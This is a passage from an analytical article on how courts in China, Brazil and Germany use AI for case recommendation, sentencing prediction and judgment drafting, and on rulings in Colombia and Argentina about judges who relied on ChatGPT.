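A warning is harder to ignore, especially when it goes to the judge's superior. The Diplomat traces this arrangement to a reform that began in 2014. Until then, superiors reviewed and approved judgments before judges could issue them. The Supreme People's Court abolished this practice because it invited improper interference, but then worried that unsupervised judges would apply the law inconsistently. Comparison with similar cases, backed by automatic alerts, replaced the superiors' review.

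The paper *人工智能辅助法官决策研究* (Research on Artificial Intelligence Assisted Judge Decision-Making) illustrates how software might detect an unusual sentence. The researchers use a model trained on 460,486 published records to predict the sentence from the case, and identify possible deviations from the gap between the predicted and actual sentences. These deviations were most common in three offences, including misappropriation of funds and harbouring criminals.

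If the model predicts eight months for a theft and the judge's draft sentence is 14 months, the judge may have been too harsh, or the model may have given too little weight to an aggravating fact. The researchers asked legal experts to examine two representative cases, far too few to estimate how often such a system would wrongly flag a sentence.

Only a few judges may need correcting. In *量刑自由裁量权的边界*, Wu Yuhao (2021) analysed nearly 50,000 Beijing judgments on theft, fraud, robbery, intentional injury and traffic offences. The judge's identity explained 5 to 11 percent of the differences in sentences. Most judges stayed close to the collective pattern, but a small number deviated markedly, some for several crimes.

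Wu proposes respecting the discretion of most judges and concentrating on the outliers. This seems more sensible than issuing an alert for every unusual draft judgment. One long prison sentence may reflect an unusual crime, but a judge whose sentences are too long for theft, fraud and robbery probably applies a different standard from her colleagues.

Besides flagging sensitive cases, software in Yibin can freeze a case if a judge breaks the procedural rules, until the court's president allows it to continue. Papagianneas contrasts this system, which managers wanted, with the one in Jiangxi, which was meant to reduce judges' workload. He concludes that both ended up strengthening supervision and reducing discretion. His evidence, too, comes from official case studies.

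Fan (2025), in *被敞视的法官* (The Judge Under Observation), argues that digital tools have turned the supervision of judges from an occasional check into continuous monitoring. Fan worries that this produces uniformity of form, with standardised procedures and outcomes, and distracts judges from the substance of each case.

There is no known official count of courts that use case pushing or deviation warnings. The nearest national figure, from an official report published in 2020, is that 93 percent of courts had digitised core functions such as case files and archives, which does not require AI. *论数字法院* (Jia 2024), an article by the president of Shanghai's high court, presents continuous quality checks and risk warnings as part of the "digital court". But Xiao and colleagues, writing from a Shanghai court in the same year, recommend adding deviation warnings to case pushing, which suggests that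 case pushing did not always include them.

### Must judges explain why they reject the software's advice?

In 2022, press reports claimed that Chinese judges had to explain in writing whenever they rejected an AI recommendation. The claim goes back to coverage of an engineering journal article by Xu Jianfeng, director of the Supreme People's Court's information centre. Stephen Chen's *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system* relays Xu's account of a system that connects to every working judge's desk, recommends laws, drafts documents and intervenes when it detects apparent errors in a verdict. Xu also said AI had cut the average judge's workload by more than a third. His position gave him an interest in presenting the technology as universal and successful.

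Chinese courts have duties similar to the one described in the press reports, but narrower. The 2020 guidance requires courts to give reasons when somebody cites a guiding case, and to keep a record of the search. Both duties apply whether or not software recommended anything. The 2021 rules on departures cover only the Supreme People's Court's own cases, and a departure leads to a discussion.

The closest match to the press claim is the practice, mentioned earlier, of making judges justify deviations to their court's leadership. The University of Cologne post describing this practice does not cite a rule behind it or say that the justification must be in writing. No known national rule fits the press claim. Caixin Global's *China's Top Court Draws Red Line on AI in Courtrooms* (2026) notes that the Supreme People's Court's 2022 opinions on AI limit it to an assisting role.

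The press claim therefore probably exaggerates a practice that exists in some courts. That may be little comfort to judges in those courts, who have to answer to their superiors either way.

### What judges do with the cases they are shown

A study of more than 10,000 judgments, most of them from 2019 to 2021, examined how openly courts deal with earlier cases. Removing irrelevant results and merging linked judgments left 806 cases that mention an identifiable guiding case and 2,883 that mention similar-case search.

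Parties cited a guiding case in 622 of the 806 cases. The courts followed it in 24 and explained why they did not in another 74. In the remaining 524 (84 percent of the 622), they gave no response, although the rules require one. Judges were more receptive to guiding cases they had found themselves, which they cited in 173 cases. Of the cases involving similar-case search, 85 percent contained no response to the party's request or submission, although judges may respond to these outside the judgment.

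Even courts that used similar cases almost never identified them in the judgment. A losing party may therefore learn that the judge compared the case with others, but not which ones.

The study found no appeal court that had expressly overturned a judgment for failing to follow a guiding case. A few sent cases back because the lower court had ignored a guiding case that a party cited or had not carried out a search. Fear of reversal may therefore be a weaker reason for judges to follow guiding cases than many scholars assume. The records would not show pressure from superiors within the court.

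Judges also keep considerable discretion when they use a guiding case, so showing them all the same case doesn't guarantee that they will apply it in the same way. The most frequently cited one concerns an elderly pedestrian hit by a car. Osteoporosis had contributed 25 percent to her injuries, but the insurer still had to pay in full because frail bones are not the victim's fault. Later courts have mostly confined this ruling to traffic accidents. Some have treated osteoporosis as a normal part of ageing, unlike diseases such as heart conditions, and have reduced compensation by as much as 80 to 90 percent where a disease contributed heavily to the harm.

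But counting citations understates the influence of earlier cases. Benjamin Chen, Zhiyu Li and colleagues (2023) searched judgments for wording that could be traced specifically to a guiding case, even where the judge had not cited it. They concluded that guiding cases matter more than people commonly assume. This fits the experiment in Zhejiang, where precedents influenced judges who rarely mentioned them.

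Some judges use similar-case search to establish facts as well as interpret the law. One judge looked up the usual daily compensation for a lorry that could not be used, to save the parties the cost of proving it. That seems harmless if the parties can dispute the figure. In a case about a married couple's debt, a court relied on statements the wife had made in an earlier lawsuit over a different debt.

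Courts also check how often people who claim compensation for defective goods have sued before, to distinguish ordinary consumers from those who buy such goods to claim damages. One claimant objected that this invaded her privacy, but the appeal court replied that the lower court was only carrying out its duties. The software gives the judge information about a party that the other side has not presented, and the party may need to know about it to respond.

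### Similar words and different sentences

Other researchers have tried to measure consistency directly by comparing the texts of judgments with the sentences imposed. Mingyang Chen analysed 523 judgments in *Does China Achieve the Goal of Treating Like Cases Alike?* (2024). According to Chen's CV, these were robbery cases.

One of the measures was cosine similarity, which treats each text as a list of word counts:

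similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) ÷ (√(a₁² + a₂² + …) × √(b₁² + b₂² + …))

Here a₁ is how many times the first word occurs in one text, and b₁ is how many times it occurs in the other. Two texts that use the same words in the same proportions score 1, and two with no words in common score 0. If courts treat like cases alike, pairs of cases with more similar facts should have more similar sentences.

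Chen found that cases with similar facts had similar reasoning, but found no significant link between how similar the cases were and how much their sentences differed. The working paper concludes that China has not yet achieved consistent judgments in similar cases.

That conclusion goes too far. Two robbery judgments that were identical except that one robber used a gun would have a similarity score of almost 1. But Chinese law normally provides for three to ten years in prison for robbery and at least ten if the robber used a gun, so the sentences should differ. *Equality before the Law* (2021), the comparison of provinces by Wang Yuzhong and colleagues, makes the same point about self-defence, which can separate two cases that otherwise read alike. A missing statistical link may therefore mean either that judges are inconsistent or that word counts are a poor measure of legal similarity.

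A larger study of 5,839 robbery and 12,243 theft judgments from 2018 to 2021 used a measure that also recognises words with related meanings. Overall, it found consistency more often than inconsistency, but judges were more consistent in their reasons than in their sentences. The reasons were more alike in complex cases than in simple ones, while the sentences were less alike.

Judgments may give similar reasons partly because they use standard wording. Yuan points out that Chinese judgments share a fixed structure and that each part starts with the same words. Comparing every robbery judgment with every other one gives about 17 million pairs, so even a very weak link could pass a significance test. The pairs are also not independent, because each judgment appears in 5,838 of them. The size of the link is therefore more informative than its statistical significance.

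### Why these records cannot isolate the software

None of these studies compared judges who used a particular tool with judges who did not. A judge who mentions a similar-case search may have used an AI system, a commercial database or an intern's keyword search, and other judges may have read cases recommended by the software without mentioning a search.

The use of similar cases also has no clear starting date, because documents from 2015, 2017 and 2019 had promoted it before the 2020 guidance did. National sentencing guidelines, which the courts have revised several times, were also meant to make sentences more uniform, so they could be the cause if sentences did become more alike after 2020.

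Changes in what courts publish also make it harder to tell whether judgments have become more consistent. By some estimates, the national database never contained more than about 70 percent of judgments. The share fell sharply from around 2021, to below 10 percent in some areas, such as administrative cases. If courts withheld more of their unusual judgments, the published ones would look increasingly consistent even if judges had not changed how they decided cases.

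No known published study compares the consistency of Chinese judgments before and after courts introduced such software. Researchers could do one if courts released complete records and the dates on which they introduced each tool. They could then compare courts that received a tool early with similar courts still waiting for it, measuring the spread of sentences by the method in *Equality before the Law*. Its researchers would have preferred to have real judges decide the same cases independently, but considered that unrealistic on a large scale.

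### Shanghai's 206 system

Shanghai provides the closest thing to a comparison with and without software. The city's 206 system supports prosecutors and judges in criminal cases, from the decision to detain a suspect to the sentence. It has been in wider use since May 2018 and was first used in a trial in 2019, according to The Decoder's *Robo-prosecutor AI automates prosecutions in China*.

To propose a sentence, the system looks for patterns in past verdicts and considers more than 50 variables, such as the suspect's employment history and whether the victim has forgiven the suspect. Wu and Lin (2025), in *Access to technology, access to justice*, studied its use in three settings. Their summary of the research, *When Algorithms Meet Justice*, reports data from Shanghai's prosecution service. Cases with AI assistance took 23 percent less time to complete, and judges accepted 75.8 percent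 of prosecutors' AI-supported sentencing recommendations, compared with 65.6 percent of those made without AI.

Based on the results, Wu and Lin write that the system appears to make sentencing more consistent. But the acceptance rate measures how often judges accept prosecutors' recommendations, which does not show whether similar cases get similar sentences. If prosecutors recommend eight months for one thief and 14 for another whose case is identical, and the judges accept both recommendations, the acceptance rate is 100 percent but the sentences differ by six months. The rate would be zero if the judges rejected both recommendations and gave each thief 11 months, even though the sentences would then be identical.

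Judges can use the system too. If the prosecutor and the judge have both seen the same prediction, their agreement may only show that it influenced them both. A wide recommendation is also easier to accept, because a judge who wants to impose four years will accept "three to five years" but reject "three years".

The gap could even arise without the software having any effect. Suppose that simple cases take ten hours and complex ones 20, and that judges accept 80 percent of recommendations in simple cases and 50 percent in complex ones. Suppose also that prosecutors use the system more often for simple cases:

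| | With the system | Without the system |
|---|---|---|
| Share of simple cases | 86% | 52% |
| Average time per case | 11.4 hours | 14.8 hours |
| Recommendations accepted | 75.8% | 65.6% |

These invented figures reproduce both of Wu and Lin's results, including the 23 percent time saving, even though the system has no effect on any individual case. Prosecutors may select cases this way without intending to. A prosecutor may use the software for an ordinary theft because its data include thousands of similar cases, and work through an unusual fraud by hand.

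Guilty pleas could have a similar effect. Under Chinese law, courts should generally accept the prosecutor's recommendation when a defendant has admitted guilt and accepted punishment. If such pleas were more common in the AI-supported cases, judges would accept more recommendations in those cases for that reason alone.

*When Algorithms Meet Justice* gives no sample sizes and does not explain why some cases went through the system and others did not. The system may well have saved time, since finding similar cases by hand is slow. To measure how much time it saved, researchers would need to compare cases of the same type and difficulty with and without the system, or assign cases to it at random.

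### Anchored prosecutors and excluded lawyers

Wu and Lin also found in their fieldwork that prosecutors who saw the system's recommendation first found it very difficult to depart from, even where the facts might have justified a different sentence. The sentencing experiments suggested the same anchoring effect, but here it occurs one stage earlier. The predicted number influences the prosecutor's recommendation, which then goes to the judge, so the software can anchor even a judge who never opens it.

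Fieldwork of this kind shows that the problem occurs among working prosecutors, whereas the Tsinghua experiment used students and deliberately skewed lists. The fieldwork cannot measure how many months the effect adds or removes.

The second problem is blame shifting. If a sentence is wrong, the prosecutor or judge can blame the algorithm, and it becomes unclear whether they, the system or its developer should be held responsible. Under the rules on judicial responsibility, judges are supposed to answer for their own decisions. This gives them a reason to follow the software even when they doubt it, because a mistake based on its suggestion may be easier to defend than one they made alone.

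The third is that defence lawyers have no access to the 206 system and cannot challenge its algorithms, which the companies behind it protect as trade secrets. They often don't know that the prosecution has used it. They do have other software, such as Fa Xiaotao, which searches for cases and predicts outcomes, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice. But lawyers can't learn from another program's prediction what the 206 system showed the prosecutor or which facts it used.

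This matters most before the trial, because 87 percent of Chinese criminal cases now go through a procedure that offers leniency in return for a guilty plea. Wu and Lin describe how a prosecutor may show the defendant a prediction of three to five years and offer to recommend the lower end. Suppose the victim has forgiven the defendant, but nobody has entered this in the system. A lawyer who could inspect the entry would spot the omission and argue for less than three years. A lawyer who can't inspect it has to advise the defendant on the offer without knowing that the prediction is based on incomplete facts.

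## Field studies of courts where software drafts the reasons

In Shenzhen, the judge decides the case first, and a language model then drafts the reasons for her to revise. In Shanghai, by contrast, a prosecutor may see a predicted sentence before settling on one. Liu and Li (2024) studied the Shenzhen process in *How do judges use large language models?* and believe it was the first systematic use of a language model by a court to write judgments. They expect judges to keep deciding first even as AI improves, because judges will remain responsible for their rulings.

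The Shenzhen courts now use this routine on a large scale. By March 2025 the system had helped to draft 160,000 documents, according to the Hong Kong Legislative Council Secretariat's *深圳市使用人工智能輔助政務情況* (2025), a fact sheet for legislators visiting the city. By the end of August 2026 the total was 678,000, according to a white paper by the Shenzhen courts cited in Southern Metropolis Daily's *从辅助办案到数智原生* (2026). The average rose from about 18,000 documents a month before March 2025 to about 30,000 a month afterwards.

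### A disputed loan, step by step

Fu Luqi, a senior judge in Shenzhen, described one of her cases in Xinhua's *China's local judicial systems embrace AI to improve efficiency*. The AI system flagged inconsistencies in the loan agreements and interest rates, which prompted further questions at the trial. She credited it with helping to resolve a long dispute in a single hearing.

A simpler, invented loan shows how the steps fit together. A lender sues for 200,000 yuan, the amount in the contract, but the bank record shows a transfer of only 180,000. He says he handed over the other 20,000 in cash. The borrower says he kept it as interest in advance. Article 670 of China's Civil Code forbids that, and a borrower whose lender does it owes only what she received. The case would go through the system roughly like this:

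1. The software extracts the names, dates, amounts and evidence from the electronic file, and the judge corrects any mistakes. The white paper says this can reduce a day's reading to less than an hour in some cases.
2. Before the hearing, the software lists the points in dispute, suggests questions and displays relevant law. Here it should pick up the two amounts and article 670.
3. At the hearing, it records both sides' statements and flags unclear points. The judge asks the lender when and where he handed over the cash.
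4. The judge doesn't believe the lender, applies article 670 and sets the debt at 180,000 yuan.
5. The model writes reasons for that outcome.
6. The judge revises the draft and issues the judgment.

Judges save time most visibly when drafting. Xinhua reports that preparing a document used to take an hour and now takes less than five minutes.

### How much of the decision stays with the judge

The fourth step provides the most important protection. According to Southern Metropolis Daily, the Shenzhen system is not allowed to generate a conclusion at the click of a button, and the judge must determine the facts, the applicable law and the outcome, so she is not anchored by a proposed outcome.

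Other courts may be less strict about the order. CGTN's *How China leverages technology to empower the judiciary in the digital age* (2025) describes a dispute in Kunshan, Jiangsu province, over whether a property management company had met its duty to keep people safe. After the hearing, Judge Zhao Yating generated more than 70 percent of the draft judgment with one click. She said the style needed work but called "the reasoning and outcome" highly satisfactory. It is unclear whether she had entered an outcome first or the software proposed one. The University of Cologne post on Chinese courts describes judges who start from a recommended outcome, then look for precedents to justify it.

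Even in Shenzhen, the court uses the software well before the judge decides. The three-step pattern in Liu and Li starts with the judge's decision, but by then she has read a summary and a list of disputed points that the software produced. According to the Hong Kong fact sheet, the court has also built some fixed rules for deciding cases into the hearing module. If the list for the loan dispute omitted interest taken in advance, the judge might never ask about the cash and so decide the case herself with an incomplete view of it.

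The same lists could make judgments more consistent. If every judge with a loan case like this one gets a reminder to compare the contract with the bank record, fewer borrowers will lose 20,000 yuan because their judge forgot to check. Reminders seem a better way to make judgments consistent than suggested outcomes, since they leave the judge to decide whom to believe. They work only if the list is good, and a gap in the list would affect every court that uses it.

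### When somebody else writes the reasons

Writing reasons can change a judge's mind. If the borrower in the loan dispute had paid interest on the full 200,000 yuan for six months without complaint, a judge who had rejected the lender's story would have to explain those payments, and she might begin to doubt her decision as she tried. A language model can explain the payments in one smooth sentence, whichever outcome it is asked to support.

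There is some experimental evidence that this effort matters. Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, gave serving Chinese judges a case along with material designed to make them dislike the defendant. The material had significantly less influence on judges who had to write their reasons before deciding than on those who decided straight away. In a second study, making judges spend time deliberating had a similar effect.

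The second result suggests that judges may benefit more from the thinking than from the writing. If so, a court could let a model draft the reasons without much harm, provided that judges spent some of the time saved thinking about the case. The comparison with Shenzhen is also imperfect, because judges there still see the reasons before they issue the judgment and can change the outcome. But reading an argument for their own view tests that view less than working out the argument themselves would.

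Liu has warned about this "echo" of bias. Liu and Li tested the idea in an experiment with real judges and found mixed evidence, so it is not an established effect of the Shenzhen system.

Liu Zhuang, who co-wrote this study and also carried out the 2018 experiments, has some ties to the Shenzhen court. He founded the legal data group at the Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data (SRIBD), according to the University of Hong Kong's *Prof. John Zhuang Liu*. The institute has since signed a cooperation agreement with the court, according to SRIBD's *Application Guidelines for "Agent Technology" in the Judicial Field*. Liu is one of two named drafters of the resulting guidelines, Meng and Liu's *司法领域智能体技术应用指南* (2026). These ties probably gave him better access than an outsider would have had. They are also a reason to want a second, independent study, although his main published concern about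 the system is unflattering to the court.

When a judgment says "the court is not persuaded that the lender paid in cash", the phrase may record what the judge thought, or the model may have generated it as a plausible reason for her decision. A 2026 article by Liu and Huijun Jia suggests that readers cannot tell which. Its title, as listed by the University of Hong Kong, describes AI reasoning as "Indistinguishable from Human, Devalued When Revealed". If that is right, a court loses respect when it discloses its use of a model, which gives it a reason not to disclose.

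Clerks and assistants draft judgments in many countries, and nobody labels their paragraphs, but a clerk who finds that the reasons don't support the decision can tell the judge. A court could also design a model to raise the best argument against the decision. If the model only writes up the chosen outcome, using it in place of a clerk removes one of the few people who might have objected.

### 744 cases per judge

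Shenzhen judges completed an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than the year before. Zheng's *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* adds that this was 261 above the average for Guangdong province. A white paper also reports that the appeal rate fell by 48 percent and that the rate at which higher courts changed judgments or sent them back fell by 65 percent.

The software surely accounts for some of the extra cases, given how much reading and drafting it does. But the white paper also credits other reforms, including changes in how the courts manage trials, more specialised judging and efforts to motivate staff. The system went live for all civil and commercial cases on 28 June 2024. Xinhua reports that between July and September, judges in those fields were already completing 49 cases a month, 48.5 percent more than a year earlier. Either a drafting tool or a change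 in management could produce such a jump quickly, so the timing does not show how much each contributed.

The size of the increase also depends on the starting point. The court's figures imply 495 cases per judge in 2024. Xinhua reported "nearly 600" that year, perhaps because it included cases that were still pending. Using Xinhua's figure, the increase would be about a quarter instead of a half.

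None of this measures how carefully judges decided. Suppose a judge spends 2,000 hours a year on cases. At 495 cases a year, she has about four hours for each, and at 744 she has two hours and 40 minutes. She has more time to think about each case than before only if the software saves her more than an hour and 20 minutes per case. The courts could find out by recording how long judges spend on the decision itself, the part of the work that the 2018 experiments suggest they should protect.

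The fall in appeals is encouraging, but it is as hard to interpret as the appeal rates in the Pakistani trial. More disputes in Shenzhen may also be ending in mediated settlements, which the parties cannot appeal. According to the Hong Kong fact sheet, the system helps mediators too.

The drop in reversals partly follows from the drop in appeals. If the courts calculate the reversal rate as a share of all judgments, a 48 percent fall in appeals would by itself cut reversals by 48 percent. The rest of the drop would mean that the share of appeals that succeeded fell by about a third, which is still substantial. But Shenzhen's intermediate court, which hears appeals from the city's district courts, uses the same system. If the software omits article 670 in both courts, they will agree, and the reversal rate will be low despite the error.

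The Supreme People's Court has built the Shenzhen system's functions into a national case-handling platform, and 23 courts in 11 provinces are trying it out, according to 百姓关注's *深圳建成全球首个AI辅助审判系统* (2026).

### Faxin and the cases it learns from

The Supreme People's Court has a language model of its own, called Faxin, which it introduced in November 2024. Sprick lists the four collections from which it draws its training data:

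- China Judgments Online, with almost 160 million decisions.
- The People's Court Case Database, which holds selected and edited cases.
- Legal Information, a library of laws, other official documents, cases and academic writing.
- Legal Answers Net, an internal platform that gives court staff guidance on applying the law.

The first collection contains most of the disagreement among Chinese judges, or at least what courts have published. The case database contains much less, because officials select its cases for other judges to follow and so have little reason to include two that contradict each other.

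Suppose that courts have considered the earlier question of whether a job in another city is an important reason for ending a lease, and have answered yes in 450 published judgments and no in 550. If the selectors choose two cases that answered no, a judge who relies on them will find support for only that reading and may conclude that the question is settled. A search of all the judgments would show plenty of support for both readings and no ruling that settles the question.

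How much this happens with Faxin depends on how much weight it gives the selected cases. A model trained mostly on the 160 million decisions would still have had both readings in its training data. But developers often give trusted sources more weight, and a search step can restrict an answer to those sources. Shenzhen's search function, for instance, offers judges statutes, judicial interpretations and reference cases as authoritative content.

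The selectors can keep out careless judgments and correct a bad reading much faster than thousands of new judgments would. They could also keep well-argued cases on both sides of an open question, though this would fit poorly with the database's purpose of making judgments uniform.

The selection is political as well as legal. Marketing material for Faxin, quoted by Sprick, says that it "steadfastly upholds a correct political orientation". This probably makes no difference in a loan dispute, but it might in a claim against a local government, and a judge would have trouble noticing that an argument was missing. Sprick found no public information on how the court tested the model, so outsiders cannot check how often it presents more than one reading.

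Sprick also cites official figures from a 2023 report on the digitisation of Chinese courts. More than 97 percent of courts used automatic case pushing, 98 percent used generative AI and 91 percent used sentencing tools. The figure for generative AI probably includes older software that fills in templates, since language models had barely reached courts by then. A court counts as a user even if its judges ignore the tool, as many early users of case pushing did.

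### Brazil's grouped appeals

Brazilian judges have even stronger reasons to want help. At the end of 2023, the country's courts had more than 80 million pending cases and about 18,000 judges, or over 4,000 cases per judge. The National Council of Justice, which oversees court administration, counted 140 AI projects in 62 courts in its 2023 survey, up from 111 the year before. Some were still in development, and the total has probably grown since.

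The Supreme Court has used its drafting tool, MARIA, since December 2024. MARIA produces three kinds of text: the *ementa*, the short summary at the top of a judgment; the report that opens a ruling on an appeal and recounts the dispute and the proceedings so far; and a first analysis of a *reclamação*, a complaint that another court or authority has disobeyed a Supreme Court decision.

The summary can mislead later judges, although it seems the most harmless because the justices have already decided by then. Lawyers and lower-court judges often search summaries and read the full judgment only if they need to. If the summary states a ruling too broadly, later judges will find that broader version. The more familiar risk is in the first analysis, which comes before the decision and may influence which precedent the justice considers.

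Other Brazilian tools group appeals so that one ruling can settle many of them. The Supreme Court's VitórIA compares the texts of cases to find those about the same issue, and Athos does similar work at the Superior Court of Justice, the highest court for federal statutes. Together with Victor, which matches appeals to existing themes, these tools could make outcomes considerably more consistent, so that thousands of people with the same claim no longer depend on which judge receives it.

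Matching appeals to precedents is difficult because two appeals can share nearly all their words and still belong under different precedents. The Supreme Court has one precedent on expensive medicines that the public health service does not normally supply, and another on medicines that the health regulator has not registered. Two patients may describe the same illness, doctor's advice and inability to pay. Which precedent applies depends on whether the regulator has registered the drug, and this fact may appear in only one line of a long file.

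Article 489 of Brazil's Code of Civil Procedure does not count a judgment as reasoned if it cites a precedent without showing why the case fits it. A language model can write a convincing paragraph about the fit whether or not anyone has checked it. The National Council of Justice's Resolution 615 of 2025 requires human supervision of such tools, but a Brazilian judge closes about 2,000 cases a year, or roughly eight per working day, which leaves little time for supervision. Staff prepare many of the decisions, so the person with time to check a draft may not be the one who signs it.

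In a 2024 survey by the National Council of Justice, about half of the judges who responded said they had used generative AI. To learn how well judges check its output, researchers would instead have to plant errors in some drafts, such as the wrong precedent in a case about an unregistered medicine, and count how many judges caught them. Asking judges whether they check would be much less informative, because few would admit that they don't.

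### Frauke and OLGA

Germany's best-known court tools do less and are easier for judges to understand. Frauke, short for *Frankfurter Urteils-Konfigurator, elektronisch* (Frankfurt electronic judgment configurator), helps judges with passengers' claims against airlines. The local court in Frankfurt, home of the country's largest airport, was receiving 10,000 to 15,000 of these claims a year when the state of Hesse developed a prototype with IBM. According to Hesse's justice ministry, Frauke extracts details such as the flight number and the length of the delay from the case file and offers the judge suitable paragraphs from earlier judgments. The ministry stresses that the judge still makes the decision.

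Suppose a flight arrived four hours late and the airline blames a storm. Under the European Union's 2004 regulation on passengers' rights, the airline owes no compensation if extraordinary circumstances caused the delay and it could not have avoided them by reasonable measures. The judge has to decide whether this storm qualifies. If she decides it doesn't, she can reuse a colleague's paragraph about ordinary bad weather.

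Text modules have an advantage over a language model because a court can read the whole collection. If a paragraph misstates the law, someone can find it and replace it for every judge at once. Until then, the mistake may appear in hundreds of judgments. Appeals are less likely to expose it because a single passenger's claim is usually too small to appeal without the court's permission.

OLGA, short for *Oberlandesgerichtsassistent* (higher regional court assistant), helps judges in Stuttgart with appeals by car buyers over manipulated diesel emissions. More than 10,000 such cases had piled up there. According to the justice ministry of Baden-Württemberg, OLGA searches the files for features such as the engine type and lets judges group appeals that raise the same questions. The judges choose the features and decide the cases.

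The diesel cases also show how quickly stored text can become wrong. In June 2023, after a ruling by the European Court of Justice, the Federal Court of Justice decided that negligence could be enough for damages of between 5 and 15 percent of the purchase price. Until then, buyers had generally needed to show that the manufacturer had deliberately deceived them. OLGA's grouping by engine type still helped judges identify which buyers might benefit, but a stored paragraph rejecting a claim because the buyer had not proved deceit was no longer useful.

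### Looking for consistency in the logs

None of these courts has published a measure of whether its judges decide similar cases more consistently than before. Caseload figures don't show this, because two Shenzhen judges could each complete 744 cases a year even if one believed every lender who claimed to have paid in cash and the other believed none.

The Shenzhen system logs its own analysis and the points at which the judge makes decisions, according to Southern Metropolis Daily. From these logs, the court could work out how often judges change the outcome after reading the model's draft. If they almost never do, either their first decisions are very good or the draft no longer helps them find mistakes. To find out which, the court could give some judges a second draft that argues for the opposite outcome and see whether they reconsider more often than the others.

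The logs could also show whether judges agree before the drafting starts. If two judges receive the same list of disputed points and still make different findings on the same evidence, the disagreement comes from the judges. If they agree only when the list is the same, the software is contributing to consistency, and someone should check whether the list is right. The court publishes the number of documents drafted, which doesn't show whether judges agree or whether the list is right.

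Interviews are better for learning how a tool influences a decision. Fu's account is useful because it identifies a moment before the judgment when the software changed what happened in court. But she cannot know how she would have decided without it, and judges who speak to state media are unlikely to be the most critical. Zhao's praise for her drafting tool and the "multiple-choice justice" complaint in the University of Cologne post both came from Jiangsu. Both descriptions may be accurate, and a platform that gives judges fewer choices may well produce more uniform judgments.

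## Court rulings and investigations after judges relied on AI

Judges interviewed about a tool mostly describe what went well. Failures tend to come to light through appeals and complaints, when someone with a reason to look for mistakes reads the judgment closely. Such cases have come up since 2023 in Colombia, Argentina, Brazil and Quebec. The courts that have ruled agree that a machine may not decide a case, but they disagree about what counts as evidence that one did and whether a judgment can stand if the judge used AI without saying so.

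### Deciding first and asking ChatGPT afterwards

A Colombian mother asked her health insurer to waive the co-payments for her autistic son's therapy and cover his transport. The insurer replied that autism was not in itself a mental disability, so the exemption did not apply. She brought a *tutela*, a fast-track claim to protect fundamental rights, and won. The insurer appealed.

In January 2023, the appeal judge upheld the decision and said in his judgment that he would use AI to extend the arguments for it. He asked ChatGPT 3.5 whether autistic minors are exempt from these payments, whether courts should grant such claims, whether the payments are a barrier to care, and whether the Constitutional Court had ruled favourably in similar cases. The chatbot broadly answered yes to all four questions, and he copied its answers into the judgment. The last answer praised the Constitutional Court's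 case law but did not name any rulings.

Colombia's Constitutional Court at first declined to review the case. Two of its judges and the national ombudsman's office then urged it to reconsider, because the country had no rules on how judges could use such tools. The Court questioned the appeal judge. It also asked ChatGPT the same questions he had asked it and compared the answers.

*Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (Corte Constitucional de Colombia, 2024) held that a judge who had used ChatGPT had not violated due process, because the chatbot had not replaced him. His judgment set out his position, the constitutional rules and a precedent with matching facts, and resolved the case before referring to ChatGPT. He also testified that he had reached his decision before using it.

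The order of a written judgment is weak evidence that the judge reached a decision before consulting a chatbot, since the judge could have consulted it before writing the first line. This judge's account is more believable than most because he volunteered what he had done and a lower court had already reached the same result. But a judge who wanted to hide a chatbot's influence could also put the AI passage last.

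The Court still criticised him for not fully meeting the principles of transparency and responsibility, even though he had printed the questions and answers. It found no privacy problem because he had entered no personal data about the boy or the parties. It told judges to follow 12 principles, including verification and human control, and gave the judiciary's governing council four months to issue guidance. The Court upheld the decision in the mother's favour and extended the transport order to cover all of her son's treatment for autism.

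### A leftover line in a robbery judgment

In June 2025, a judge in Esquel, in the Argentine province of Chubut, sentenced a man to two and a half years in prison for breaking into a flat and stealing 2,000 pesos and 400 dollars. The case relied heavily on neighbours' security cameras and on an expert who compared the images with the defendant and his car. The defence objected that it had seen no formal records of how the police extracted the footage, and that the expert's report was dated later than the notified date of the examination.

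Point IV of the judgment rejected both objections. The sentence "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste" appeared just above it.

The defence appealed on other grounds. The three appeal judges noticed the sentence themselves, and one of them, Carina Estefanía, wrote that without it they would never have discovered that the judge had used AI. They could not tell which chatbot he had used or what he had asked it. He might have asked it to tidy the wording of reasons he had already worked out, or to tell him how to answer the defence.

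In *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel, 2025), the appeal judges annulled the conviction on their own initiative and ordered a new trial. Because they could not trace how the trial judge had reached his conclusions, they held that the judgment lacked the reasoning that the provincial constitution requires. They also saw a risk that he had delegated the decision to AI, which would violate the right to a "natural judge", the court designated in advance by law. One of the three appeal judges, Martín Zacchino, added that the appeal court could not supply new reasons itself, because it would then be deciding the objections for the first time and the defendant would lose his right to have a second court review them.

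The judge's silence about his use of AI also counted against him. Chubut's binding directives on generative AI require human review of its output and forbid judges to delegate decisions to it. Estefanía concluded that the principles of transparency and supervision also oblige a judge to record in the judgment how AI helped.

Prosecutors challenged the annulment, and in March 2026 the province's highest court reversed it. The court held in *Provincia del Chubut c/ Payalef* (Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, 2026) that a judgment may be annulled only if an irregularity has substantially affected a constitutional guarantee or caused a party concrete harm. Uncertainty about how the judge drafted the text is not enough. An appeal court reviews the reasons a judge states and does not investigate which books, colleagues or software the judge consulted. Deliberation is secret, and the court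 feared that making judges account for their materials would threaten their independence. The AI directives remain binding, but breaking them does not by itself invalidate a judgment. The case went back to a newly composed appeal chamber, which must decide the defendant's original complaints.

A mistake in point IV supports this approach. Point IV described the footage as "presented and reproduced", but Zacchino noted that the prosecution never played it at the trial. The defence can challenge that mistake whether a person or a chatbot made it, because it is in the text.

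Other faults would not be visible in the ruling. If the judge had asked the chatbot only for reasons to reject the objections, and it had left out a strong argument for accepting one of them, Point IV would read just as smoothly. The defendant would have to show that the use of AI had harmed him, but only the judge would know what he had asked the chatbot.

The conviction might have survived the first appeal under the Colombian test, because the Esquel judge had announced his verdict orally at the end of the trial and written his reasons later. That was better evidence than there was in Colombia that the judge had decided before drafting. Zacchino considered the oral verdict but noted that it mentioned the two objections only briefly.

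### Rulings that no court had made

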